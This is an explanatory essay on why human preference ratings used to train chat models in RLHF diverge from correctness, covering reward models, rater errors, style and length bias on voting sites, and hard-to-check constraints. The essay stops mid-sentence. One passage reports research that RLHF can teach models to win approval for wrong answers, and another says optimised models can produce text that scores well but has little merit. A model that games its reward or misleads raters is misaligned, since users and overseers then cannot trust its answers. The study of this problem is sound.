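# Why human preference ratings differ from correctness, and what they cost

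## What is a preference rating, and how is it used in training?

A preference rating is a person's judgement of which of two replies from a language model is better, or a score for how good one reply is overall. Companies that build chat assistants pay raters for these judgements and use them to adjust a model that has already learned to predict text. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known through ChatGPT at the end of 2022. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists it as one of three methods now used after a model's first training. The other two are imitation of good example replies and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

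How useful preference ratings are for training depends on how they relate to correctness. Correctness here means that a reply is true, works, or meets every stated requirement, regardless of what anyone thinks of it.

### A notice with five constraints

Suppose a children's museum asks a model for a notice about its puppet workshop. The notice must have at most 120 words and exactly three bullet points, name exactly one price, and use a tone that suits seven-year-olds. It must also give no date, because the museum wants to reuse the text every month. A constraint is any requirement in the request that the reply has to meet, so this request has five.

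Reply A opens with a sock who has lost his twin and wants a new career on the stage. Its three bullet points are funny, it gives the price (£4), and its last line invites everybody to come on Saturday 14 June. It is 112 words long. Reply B explains in short, friendly sentences what a puppet workshop is, lists what to bring, what to make and what to take home, and gives the price. It isn't entertaining to read. It is 74 words long and doesn't give the date.

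Most people who saw the two side by side would probably choose A, but only B is correct, because the museum asked for five things and A provides four. A rater might notice the problem with the date and still prefer A because it is much livelier, in which case her rating accurately reflects her preference. Or she might not notice the problem. The dataset will contain the same entry, "A over B", in both cases, so nobody who uses it later can tell whether she preferred A despite the error or missed it.

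### From ratings to a trained model

The standard method for training on preference ratings comes from OpenAI. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn GPT-3, which only continued the text it was given, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. They hired about 40 contractors, who started by writing good replies to sample requests. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these replies so that it would answer requests at all, and then used preference ratings to train it further.

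First the model produces several replies to the same prompt, which differ because it picks each word partly at random. Ouyang and colleagues showed a rater between four and nine replies at a time and asked for a ranking. Ranking four replies gives 6 pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36. Other developers show two replies and a graded scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Lambert notes that they commonly reduce the answer to a binary choice before training, which removes the difference between a strong preference and a hesitant one.

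The developers use the comparisons to fit a reward model, which is a second language model whose final layer outputs a single number instead of the next word. Fitting adjusts the model until the replies that raters preferred tend to get higher numbers. Ouyang and colleagues used rankings on 33,000 prompts. The reward model can then score replies that no rater has seen. The last step of training needs a great many of these scores, and collecting them from people would be slow and expensive.

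In that last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty for diverging from the model they started with. Without it, the language model can learn to produce text that scores well but has little other merit. Developers can then collect comparisons of the improved model's replies, fit a new reward model, and train the language model again.

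Raters preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Some measures of correctness improved too. On tasks that required sticking to a supplied text, the InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But the main measure was the preference of people who had not written the requests, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a rater might interpret a request differently from what its author intended. They also told raters to prioritize helpfulness to the user during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about".

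### The formula behind the reward model

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. If reply A has the score r_A and reply B the score r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Suppose the reward model gives the sock notice (A) a score of 2.0 and the plain notice (B) a score of 0.5. Then r_B − r_A is −1.5, exp(−1.5) is about 0.22, and the probability that a rater prefers A is 1/1.22, or 0.82. In other words, the model predicts that 82 raters in 100 would choose A. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same result, because the probability depends only on the difference between the scores.

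When developers fit the reward model to raters' choices, the penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.20 if the rater picks A and 1.70 if the rater picks B. The fitting procedure adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average penalty. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

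The formula contains only two scores, with no term for whether a reply is true, whether a program runs, or whether a notice includes a date. Correctness can affect the scores only through the labels. If someone builds the pairs so that the chosen answer to a maths problem is always right and the rejected one always wrong, which Lambert describes as an established practice, the same formula yields a score that tracks correctness. With ordinary raters, the score reflects whatever influenced their choices. That may be accuracy, but it may also be a confident manner. Another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), gives the example of a wrong answer delivered confidently. A reply that wins a comparison may still be wrong, because raters chose it only over the alternatives shown, and all of the replies may be wrong.

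A preference rating evidently reflects much besides accuracy. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed a public dataset in which 1,396 participants first stated how much various qualities mattered to them, then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models on a scale of 1 to 100. Factual accuracy scored 88.7 out of 100 for importance, just behind helpfulness. Yet length, formatting and refusal language, none of which the survey had mentioned, were associated with the ratings at least as strongly as the text features the researchers used to represent the stated qualities. Those features are rough measures, and participants who cared about a quality tended to favour models that other people found strong in it, so accuracy may matter more than the comparison suggests. The conversations also date from late 2023.

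### Correct, approved, scored

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that people conflate when they use the term "human feedback" loosely.

The oracle reward measures what developers actually want, such as whether an answer is correct. Establishing it typically takes experts with no time limit, sometimes several per item, which is too expensive for training at scale. The human reward is one person's judgment under a time limit. In the paper's study, people had three minutes for a question about a long passage and ten for a program. The proxy human reward is an automatic substitute for that judgment, usually a reward model's output, and is the reward that training increases. For the sock notice, the oracle reward is 0 because of the date, the human reward may well be 1, and the proxy is 2.0.

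A reward model's scores can differ from correctness because people approve of things that are wrong and because the model mispredicts what people prefer. Ouyang and colleagues found that reward models fitted to some of their raters picked the reply that other raters preferred 69.6% of the time. The raters who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. By these figures, the reward models predicted a rater's choice nearly as well as a fellow rater would have, but the figures don't measure whether the raters were right. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert accordingly calls reward-model accuracy a proxy for a proxy.

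Wen and colleagues asked people whether an answer was correct, not which answer they liked, so approving a wrong answer was a mistake rather than a matter of taste. They worried that training a model to win people's approval, a proxy for correctness, would make it better at winning approval for wrong answers, and they went on to test this.

### Hard and soft constraints

Correctness has an exact definition for a request like the museum's. *VerIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) treats a request as a task plus a set of constraints, and a reply follows the instruction only if it meets all of them, so a reply that meets four out of five fails. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) uses the same rule. Five is a plausible number of constraints, since the training requests that Peng and colleagues assembled contain 6.2 on average, though these came from software rather than users.

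*Step-by-Step Mastery* (2025) distinguishes hard constraints from soft ones by whether they can be written as specific rules for a program to apply. Length, format and the presence of a keyword are hard constraints because a short program can check them, while style is a soft constraint because checking it takes judgement. The museum's word limit and three bullet points are therefore hard constraints, and the tone for seven-year-olds is a soft one.

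A program can check most, but not all, of the ban on dates. Searching for month names and numerals will catch "14 June" but miss "the first Saturday of the holidays". The price has the same problem, since "£4" is easy to find but "half that for little brothers" is a second price without a digit in it. Peng and colleagues were cautious, using code to check only length, format and keywords and leaving everything else to an AI judge, a language model that assesses another model's output.

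A preference rating on its own combines two judgments that OpenAI's evaluation form for InstructGPT recorded separately. Raters scored each reply's overall quality from 1 to 7 and, in another field, answered yes or no to whether it satisfied the constraint in the instruction.

### Where preference is the proper target

Some requests have no correct answer. Lambert presents two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one from GPT-4o, and asks which is better. That question has no answer key, unlike the question of who is president of the United States. The reader's preference is what developers want to know, not a substitute for a more exact measurement.

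Such requests are common. Open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues collected from OpenAI's customers, compared with about 18% for classification and question answering. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a study of writing preferences across cultures, reports that writing tasks make up over 40% of all interactions with language models.

Which reply counts as "preferred" can depend on who is rating. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) tested seven reward models on subjective everyday requests, and none exceeded 70% accuracy. The paper explains this by saying that people split roughly 70:30 on such requests and have no unified preference. If that is right, a reward model that gives each reply one score for everybody will be wrong about the remaining 30%, however good it becomes.

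A single request often involves both taste and correctness. In Lambert's second version of the goldfish request, every sentence must start with the letter g. Anyone can check whether a poem follows that rule, though which poem is nicer is still a matter of taste. The museum's notice would fall under "generation" in OpenAI's count, yet most of its constraints can be checked objectively.

### The argument in three claims

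The argument against relying on preference ratings comes down to these claims.

1. Preference is not correctness. A rating records which reply somebody liked better, and a reply can win while being false, broken or in breach of the request. This would hold even if raters never overlooked anything, since a careful rater may see the date and still like the sock.

2. Raters err on complex constraints. When a request carries many requirements, people who are trying to check them miss violations. If so, asking raters "is it correct?" in place of "which is better?" would not by itself repair the data.

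3. Per-example feedback is a recurring cost. Per-example feedback is human judgement that a developer buys separately for each output, as opposed to a rule that somebody writes once and applies to many. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, names the cost and complexity of collection as one of the two main difficulties with such data. The other is the need for on-policy data, meaning ratings of outputs from the model now in training and not from an older or different one. On this view each new model, and each new skill, calls for another round of ratings, whereas a word counter written for the museum's notice would work unchanged on the next million notices, whichever model produced them.

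## How closely do preference ratings follow correctness?

Preference and correctness are different by definition, but if raters almost always preferred the accurate reply, developers could ignore the difference. To find out whether they do, researchers need judgements of both how much people like a set of replies and what is wrong with those same replies.

### Which errors lower a score

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) collected both preference ratings and judgments of correctness. They used requests for news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. The replies came from four models of the time and from the datasets' reference texts.

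One group of crowdworkers scored each reply from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A second group, which excluded anyone from the first, answered ten yes-or-no questions about errors: whether the reply was harmful, ungrammatical, repetitive, off topic, self-contradictory or factually wrong, and whether it misrepresented something in the request, ignored a required format or length, refused a reasonable request, or acted as if the chatbot were a person. This second group had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. Together, the two groups produced 4,440 annotations of 900 replies, including quality checks.

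The researchers then fitted a regression that predicts a reply's overall score from its error marks. Each type of error gets a weight, which is the number of points the score is expected to drop when that error is present and the other marks stay the same. They used lasso, a method that sets a weight to zero if it improves the prediction too little. Six of the ten types kept a nonzero weight. Refusing a reasonable request had the largest weight, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request had much smaller ones. The four types that dropped out occurred in fewer than 1% of replies, so the experiment can't show how much raters mind them.

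The low weight on facts could mean that raters noticed errors and forgave them, or that they never noticed them. The regression can't distinguish the two, and the entry "A over B" for the museum's notice has the same ambiguity. Checkers also marked factual errors less reliably than refusals. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, they agreed at 0.94 on whether a reply was a refusal and at 0.64 on whether it was factually wrong. If checkers flag the wrong replies, the flagged replies won't score much lower than the rest, which pulls the weight towards zero. So the low weight probably combines indifference, oversight and measurement error, in unknown proportions.

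Hosking and colleagues also found that raters have trouble judging one quality at a time. As an attention check, they showed raters some replies that the same model had written to a different request. Raters gave these replies the lower overall score more than 97% of the time, so they were evidently paying attention. But they also marked them more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory, even though being paired with the wrong request doesn't affect either quality. Correct instructions for descaling a kettle, for example, are still correct if the request was about sloe gin. The researchers suspected that raters form a general impression first, and that it influences their answers to the specific questions.

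Asking people about errors also changes what they say they prefer. The error checkers gave overall scores too, and these followed the errors more closely than the scores of people who had never seen the list.

*Style Over Substance* (2025) found a similar order of priorities in a later experiment. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Readers can notice a grammatical mistake from the sentence alone, but they have to know or look up the correct date to notice a false one.

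### Confident replies and unnoticed errors

Hosking and colleagues suspected that a confident tone makes errors harder to notice, and tested this in a second experiment. They had models write 1,500 more replies, some of them under an instruction that raters didn't see. One instruction was to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Another was to sound cautious and uncertain, as if unfamiliar with the topic. A third was to use simple language, and a fourth was to use complex language.

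Such an instruction might change how many errors a reply contains, as well as how it sounds. The authors therefore checked 300 replies carefully themselves and used their own labels as an estimate of the true error rate. These are the shares of replies with a factual error, leaving out refusals:

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers' estimate | Authors' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
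| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authors found the most errors in the assertive replies, where crowdworkers found the fewest. The authors found a factual error in about one in four assertive replies, while crowdworkers found one in only about one in 45. Similarly, the authors judged that 19.3% of assertive replies misrepresented the request, but crowdworkers reported this in only 2.6%. Cautious replies tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

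The paper acknowledges that its labels are not strictly unbiased, and there are only 300 of them. If they were spread evenly over the five versions of the instruction, each version had about 60. At that size, 24.6% is about 15 replies, so changing a handful of labels would move it noticeably. But that uncertainty is far too small to explain the difference between 2.2% and 24.6%.

A third group of raters judged how assertive each reply was. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Complexity of language had a correlation of 0.53 with the same scores. The correlation with assertiveness doesn't by itself show that raters reward confidence. A reply may seem assertive because it is good, since somebody who knows how to make sloe gin has no reason to hedge. A stronger model may also write replies that are both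 more useful and more assertive, without either quality causing the other.

The researchers used hidden instructions to set the tone of the replies, which gives slightly better evidence of its effect than observing tone alone. Raters scored assertive replies slightly higher than ordinary ones and cautious replies lowest. But a model that writes as if it were unfamiliar with a topic will probably leave out useful content as well as sound less confident. To isolate the effect of tone, a researcher would have to write the same facts in two tones and change nothing else.

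### Scores and choices can contradict each other

If raters had a fixed opinion of every reply, it wouldn't matter whether they were asked for a score or a choice. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both in *Peering Through Preferences*. People scored single replies from 1 to 7. Separately, people saw two replies side by side and picked the better one or called them equal. The researchers converted the scores into choices, so that a 5 beats a 4 and two 5s make a tie, and compared these with the direct choices for 500 pairs.

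The two methods gave the same verdict on 40.6% of the pairs, so Bansal and colleagues report that about 60% of the feedback is inconsistent. Most of these inconsistencies are mild. In about 45% of the pairs, one method produced a winner and the other a tie, which can easily happen when two decent replies both score 6 and a side-by-side comparison reveals a small difference. The methods picked opposite winners in 14.2% of the pairs, but that is about a third of the pairs where both produced a winner.

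Some of this disagreement comes from differences between raters rather than from the form of the question. Bansal and colleagues also compared one person's choice with the majority choice of three others and found 62.7% agreement, counting half a point when only one side said "equal". Under the same rule, agreement between scores and choices is about 63%. Changing the question therefore seems to change the verdict roughly as much as changing the rater does.

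When the researchers asked some raters for their reasons, they found that the raters had applied different standards. In one example, people who compared two replies side by side favoured the denser one and found the other dull. People who scored the replies separately marked the dense one down heavily, partly because they thought it hadn't followed the instructions. The paper's abstract describes the opposite tendency, with people scoring dense replies higher and preferring accuracy in direct comparisons, so scoring can't be relied on to bring out correctness, or comparison to bring out taste.

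Which system did better also depended on whether people scored replies or chose between them. The researchers trained one reward model on scores and another on choices, both collected from GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 replies from a small language model. People then compared the picks with replies from an older OpenAI model. In side-by-side judgements, the system built on choices won 45.1% of the time and the system built on scores 39.2%. When people gave scores instead, the system built on scores was slightly ahead. The truth of a reply doesn't depend on how people rate it, so at least one of these results must reflect something other than correctness.

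### Ratings without a settled preference

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) ask whether RLHF data always reflect genuine preferences. They draw on a finding from political surveys in the 1960s that many people who answered the same question twice, months apart, gave nearly random answers. These people had no opinion but answered anyway, and survey researchers call such a response a non-attitude. People also form constructed preferences, which they assemble on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. These carry some information about what a person values, but they may change with the wording.

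To look for non-attitudes and constructed preferences, Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a public collection of chat ratings, for cases in which one person had rated nearly identical material more than once. In 136 of 683 such pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They examined 44 inconsistencies in which the request, the reply and the model were the same, and classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One person had rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

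All 44 cases were inconsistent to begin with, so these proportions don't describe ratings in general. About four-fifths of the near-identical pairs in PRISM were consistent by the paper's threshold, and the paper suggests that people often have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better.

Their most consequential result comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a request is from 0 to 100. Raters who contradicted themselves less than the median rater gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher, on average, than the others. When the researchers removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of requests. If inconsistency were only random noise, removing them should have made the average ratings steadier without shifting them in one direction.

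Part of the difference may come from the 100-point scale, though. A rater who gives most requests 95 or 100 has little room to contradict herself, so harshness may make her look consistent. The paper also leaves open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

These results don't measure factual accuracy. Harmfulness has no answer key here, so nobody can say whether the verdict before or after a flip was right. The 18.6% figure calls into question the validity of the ratings, meaning whether they measure opinions that the raters actually hold. Even valid ratings can be inaccurate. A rater who firmly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will prefer the wrong answer whatever the wording, and will pass every consistency test in the paper.

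### Length and formatting on public voting sites

The largest public collections of preference ratings come from voting sites. On Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena, a visitor types a request and sees replies from two unnamed models. The visitor then votes for one of them, declares a tie or says that both are bad. The site reveals the models' names after the vote. It ranks the models from the votes using the Bradley–Terry formula, which here scores each model rather than each reply. Voters choose their own questions and don't have to check the answers.

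*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025) measured which traits winning replies have. For each pair of replies in a set of Arena data, an AI judge decided which was more verbose, which was more factually correct, and so on through a list of traits. The researchers then compared these judgments with the human votes. They scored each trait from −1 to 1 by multiplying how far the judgments and votes agree beyond chance by the share of pairs in which the trait distinguishes the two replies.

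More structured formatting scored 0.17 and greater verbosity 0.16. Factual correctness came third at 0.11, just ahead of giving more examples and making more confident statements, both at 0.10. Admitting limitations or uncertainty scored −0.05. Votes therefore correlate with accuracy, but less strongly than with structured formatting and length. An AI judged accuracy, however, and any factual errors it missed would weaken the measured link between votes and accuracy. Findeis and colleagues also stress that these correlations don't establish what voters intended.

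Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, examined 137,293 votes on Compar:IA, a voting site run by the French government. They added terms for each reply's appearance to the Bradley–Terry formula, so they could compare formatting after accounting for which model wrote the reply. A reply with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning. When they also accounted for length, vocabulary and sentence structure, the figure fell to 11%. With that increase, a reply that would otherwise win 50% of the time would win about 52.6% of the time.

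In the full analysis, length on its own went with 8.3% higher odds of being preferred, and a more varied vocabulary with 16.8%. These averages cover very different situations. Extra length went with 44.6% higher odds among short replies, but only 6.3% among long ones. Bold text had a 15.8% advantage when users voted after a single exchange with the models, but only 3.1% when they voted after several. People may give formatting less weight once they know the models better, but users who continue a conversation may also differ from those who don't.

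People don't always prefer longer replies, either. Bansal and colleagues found no discernible difference in average length between the replies people chose and those they rejected, although the researchers had limited every reply to 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words. Hosking and colleagues found that scores rose with length until the reply became repetitive.

#### Style control

Voting sites try to separate these effects from the rest of a model's appeal with a statistical adjustment called style control. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe the method. The article appeared first as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), when the research group of that name ran the site. Style control adds terms for the difference in appearance to the Bradley–Terry formula:

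P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)))

Here β_A and β_B are the models' scores, each z is the difference between the two replies in one style feature, and each γ is a weight fitted to the votes. The features Li and colleagues used were length in tokens and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. They divided the difference in length by the combined length, because 20 extra tokens are hardly noticeable in a reply of 500 but double a reply of 20. The γ terms account for the average advantage of long or heavily formatted replies, so the β scores describe how the models would compare if their replies had the same style.

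Length had by far the largest effect on Arena in 2024. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds emoji and emotional tone to the adjustment, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), which covers a competing site, also adjusts for loading time.

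Adjusting for style can change rankings dramatically. In July 2026, GPT-5.3 ranked 47th on Compar:IA with style control off and first with it on. Turning it on moved Mistral Medium from second to 28th. The adjusted ranking will seem more sensible to people who expected GPT-5.3 to lead, but Zilinskas and colleagues note that this expectation comes from other evaluations and doesn't validate the method.

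They compared both rankings with tests that don't use votes. For the 38 models they could match to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the raw ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the index. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation to 0.70, and adjusting for length and language as well lowered it to 0.64. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with an answer key, the correlations for 32 models were 0.75, 0.74 and 0.66, in the same order. The differences for formatting alone are small enough to be chance, but neither comparison gives any sign that style control brings a ranking closer to correctness.

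This is probably because style and substance overlap. A longer reply may win because it looks thorough, or because it covers something the shorter one left out. Style control removes a bias in the first case, but penalises a model for being complete in the second. The formula still has no term for truth, so the adjustment treats both cases the same. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is observational, and Zilinskas and colleagues call for an experiment that changes the presentation while keeping the content fixed.

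#### Checking votes against facts

Very few people have checked whether the replies that win preference votes are correct. Surge AI, a company that supplies human-labelled data to AI developers, reviewed 500 LMArena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, the winning reply claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular pan. The rectangular pan is nearly twice as large, with an area of 117 square inches compared with about 64 for the round one.

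The example is damning, but the percentage is hard to use. Surge AI sells an alternative to volunteer votes, and it does not explain how it chose the 500 votes, who reviewed them or what counted as disagreement. Choosing between two replies by coin toss would produce 50% disagreement. If the 52% figure were representative, the votes would contain practically no information about quality as the company judges it. That is hard to reconcile with correlations above 0.7 between vote rankings and benchmark scores. Many of the disagreements may have been over close calls or matters of taste.

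People who want the truth can still vote for a false reply if they can't tell it is false. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed what 1,500 participants in the PRISM survey said they wanted from an AI system. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, although people meant different things by it: some wanted sources, some expert opinion, and some unpopular views.

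Dishonest voters may also distort vote rankings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) cites research suggesting that people can push a model up the Arena ranking through coordinated voting. It adds that the site may have made this easier by telling developers when testing of their model would begin and under which alias.

### Why flawed votes can still rank models

A correlation of 0.72 is far from perfect, but much higher than the quality of individual votes might suggest. Two rankings with that correlation typically put about three out of four pairs of models in the same order. Voters who ask about whatever they like, and check little or nothing, reproduce much of the ranking from tests with answer keys.

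Other studies support the same conclusion. Caoui, an economist at the University of Toronto, used LMArena data to estimate how much users value different qualities in a model. He attributes 61% of the average user's estimated welfare gain to improvements in model intelligence, and 71% for coding. On *SciArena* (2025), a site where researchers vote on answers about scientific literature, experts tended to judge the same pair of answers similarly. Their agreement rules out random voting, but it doesn't prove their judgements were correct, since experts can share a mistake.

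Comparisons between models also appear to stay stable when absolute judgments change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes on models that had not changed. For the same pair of models, the share of voters who said that both replies were bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024. It rose even among votes from the same internet address, so a change in who was voting doesn't fully explain the increase. Voters had apparently become harder to satisfy as other models improved. Yet in 2024, among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend. A developer who compared approval rates from different months would wrongly conclude that the older model had deteriorated, but comparing the two models side by side would give the same order as before. Chen and colleagues had no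 access to the text of the replies, so they could not check whether that order was correct.

A simple calculation explains how poor votes can add up to a good ranking. Suppose model X answers 80% of questions correctly and model Y 60%, and that their errors are independent. On 32% of questions only X is right (0.8 × 0.4). On 12% only Y is right (0.2 × 0.6). On the remaining 56% they are both right or both wrong. Suppose also that voters are weak judges. When exactly one reply is right, they choose it only 60% of the time, and otherwise they toss a coin. X's share of the votes is then

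0.32 × 0.6 + 0.12 × 0.4 + 0.56 × 0.5 = 0.52

When only one of the two replies was correct, 40% of votes went to the wrong one. X still leads by 52 to 48. With 10,000 votes, the standard error of X's share is half a percentage point, so chance is very unlikely to reverse the order. The mistakes largely cancel because they are as likely to favour one model as the other.

Errors in votes stop cancelling when they have a common cause. Suppose Y's replies contain one standard deviation more bold text than X's, and this causes the 11% increase in odds that Zilinskas and colleagues found on average. X's share then drops from 52% to 49.4%, and Y leads despite being less accurate. Collecting more votes would only make the wrong order look more certain. Style control could restore the correct order here, because the bold text has nothing to do with accuracy. It would do harm if Y used bold text to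 mark the steps of better explanations.

Bias in the ratings matters more when the models are closer in quality. A bias of two or three percentage points can easily decide a 51 to 49 result but cannot reverse a 70 to 30 one. Similarly, for individual replies, Bansal and colleagues found that pairs on which scores and choices contradicted each other were closer in perceived quality than other pairs. Preference ratings are therefore most useful for telling good replies from obviously bad ones, and least useful for choosing between two fluent replies when one contains a small mistake stated confidently.

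## Why is a complex constraint hard for a person to check?

A rater can check some of the five constraints in the museum's notice at a glance, such as whether there are three bullet points. Other constraints require her to count, search the whole text, decide whether a condition holds, or check something other than the reply. Even an attentive rater can get these wrong, and when a request combines several of them, a single mistake makes the verdict wrong.

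### Counting and searching

People can recognize small numbers at a glance, but not large ones. A reader can't tell without counting whether a notice has 112 words or 128, although only the first meets the museum's limit. *CAPITU* (Bonás, Malaquias Junior and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models follow instructions in Brazilian Portuguese. One task was to comment on a Clarice Lispector novel in exactly 180 words. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a fluent comment, but it was 148 words long.

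A word processor could check that in a second, if the rater thought of using one. It would help less with another constraint in the same request, which allowed no word to appear more than five times. To check that by hand, she would have to keep a tally of every common word. In another test, a review of the novel *Iracema* could contain at most four words ending in -ando, -endo or -indo, which are roughly the Portuguese counterparts of -ing. A Qwen3 model used eight. These endings are so common in Portuguese literary criticism that someone reading for meaning would hardly notice them.

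Searching takes longer when the constraint is a ban. A rater checking whether the notice gives a price can stop at "£4". If the notice must not give a date, she has to keep reading until she finds one or reaches the end, and in the sock notice the date is in the last line. "Exactly one price" requires both kinds of search, because she has to find the first price and then keep looking for a second.

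Some searches also need judgement at every step. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to bold every adjective that expresses a feeling. The rater has to find each adjective, decide whether it expresses a feeling, and check whether it is bold. An adjective that the model left unbolded looks like ordinary text, so it is easy to miss.

A short phrase can break a constraint without looking wrong. *VCIFBench* (Xu, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested models on requests about short videos. One request was for a neutral description of how a face changes, with no interpretation of the emotion, but some replies included phrases such as "he appears to be happy". Most readers would accept that as a description, so a rater has to keep the constraint in mind to recognise the violation.

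### Conditions, chains and branches

The museum's five constraints all apply at once, whatever the reply contains, but other requests have more structure. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024) classified the ways constraints combine in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* and built a test, ComplexBench, around them.

| Composition | Example | What a rater has to work out |
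|---|---|---|
| And | Summarise the news in bullet points, within 100 words | Whether the reply meets each constraint |
| Chain | Introduce the *Mona Lisa*, giving first its year, then its background, then its impact | Whether each step is there, in order, and correct |
| Selection | Describe a painting in English if it contains an animal, and otherwise in Chinese | Which branch applies, and then whether the reply meets its constraints |
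| Nested | Analyse a customer's comment. If it is positive, identify the products. If it is negative, find the reason, and continue in one of two ways depending on whether the reason concerns the products | Every condition on the way to the right branch |

When a constraint depends on a condition, the rater can't start checking the response until she knows whether the condition holds. A good description of the *Mona Lisa* in Chinese is correct under the rule in the table. Wen, Ke and colleagues also wrote versions of such requests that changed only the deciding fact, for example by replacing the *Mona Lisa* with a painting of a galloping horse. A description in Chinese is then wrong, however well written, and the rater can find the mistake only by checking what the painting shows.

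In one pair of requests from Xu and colleagues, a model has to decide whether the plant in a video is reviving or wilting, and each answer brings its own constraints. If the plant is wilting, for instance, the reply must mark visible signs of deterioration with double asterisks and use no descriptive word about the flower's condition more than twice. Some of the videos in the test come in pairs, one played forwards and one backwards, so each answer is right for one of them. A reply about wilting could place all its asterisks correctly and still be wrong because the plant was reviving.

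A mistake about a condition affects more than one verdict. ComplexBench scores each reply with yes-or-no questions, 5,306 of them for 1,150 requests, and some questions depend on others. If the reply takes the wrong branch, every question about that branch counts as a "no". Questions about later steps in a chain also count as "no" if those steps build on one that failed. A rater who checks each constraint but not whether the reply took the right branch will get multiple answers wrong.

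How often raters see such requests depends on whose requests they rate. Wen, Ke and colleagues examined 300 requests from individual users of a large chat service and 300 from business and research users. The individuals' requests mostly combined constraints in simple ways, while the professional requests also contained selections and nested structures.

Constraints can also contradict one another. Xu and colleagues wrote 100 requests in which each constraint was reasonable but no reply could meet them all. One cooking request required the reply to mention the visible ingredients, but also required every substantive noun phrase to refer only to a person or a utensil. Of 1,000 replies from ten models, only 60 pointed out a conflict. A rater who compares two of the other replies may not realise that both had to break a constraint, and will probably favour the one whose violation she overlooked.

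### Requirements the rater can't see in the reply

Suppose the museum writes in its first message that none of its texts may use the word "kids", and asks for the puppet notice four messages later. A rater who reads only the last message and the reply cannot catch a violation. She has to read the whole conversation and decide which earlier instructions still apply. The people who corrected the checklists for *IF-RewardBench* had to remove a category of "expired" constraints, which came from earlier in the conversation and no longer applied to the latest request.

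Developers can also give the model standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's conversation begins. In one example from the benchmark, the system prompt calls for exactly three bullet points, four sections and at least two words in capitals. The user then asks for a blog post with five bullet points, two sections and no words in capitals. The benchmark gives priority to the system prompt, so the correct reply ignores the user's format. To anyone who reads only the user's message, this reply looks disobedient, and most AI judges made that mistake. On requests from a source full of such conflicts, 14 of the 16 judges whose scores the paper lists ranked replies less accurately than chance.

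Facts are similarly hard to check. A rater can see at once that a reply gives a year for the *Mona Lisa*, or that the notice names exactly one price, but she needs a reference work or the museum's price list to know whether the year or price is right. The crowdworkers in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues were told to look things up and still missed most of the factual errors in assertive replies. Code is also hard to check, since a rater often has to run a program to learn whether it works.

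The studies of constraints provide little evidence on this problem. Wen, Niu and colleagues removed requests that required highly specialised knowledge before measuring how well people check constraints, so their results leave out some of the hardest cases.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a request has six constraints, and a rater judges each one correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all six of her verdicts are right is

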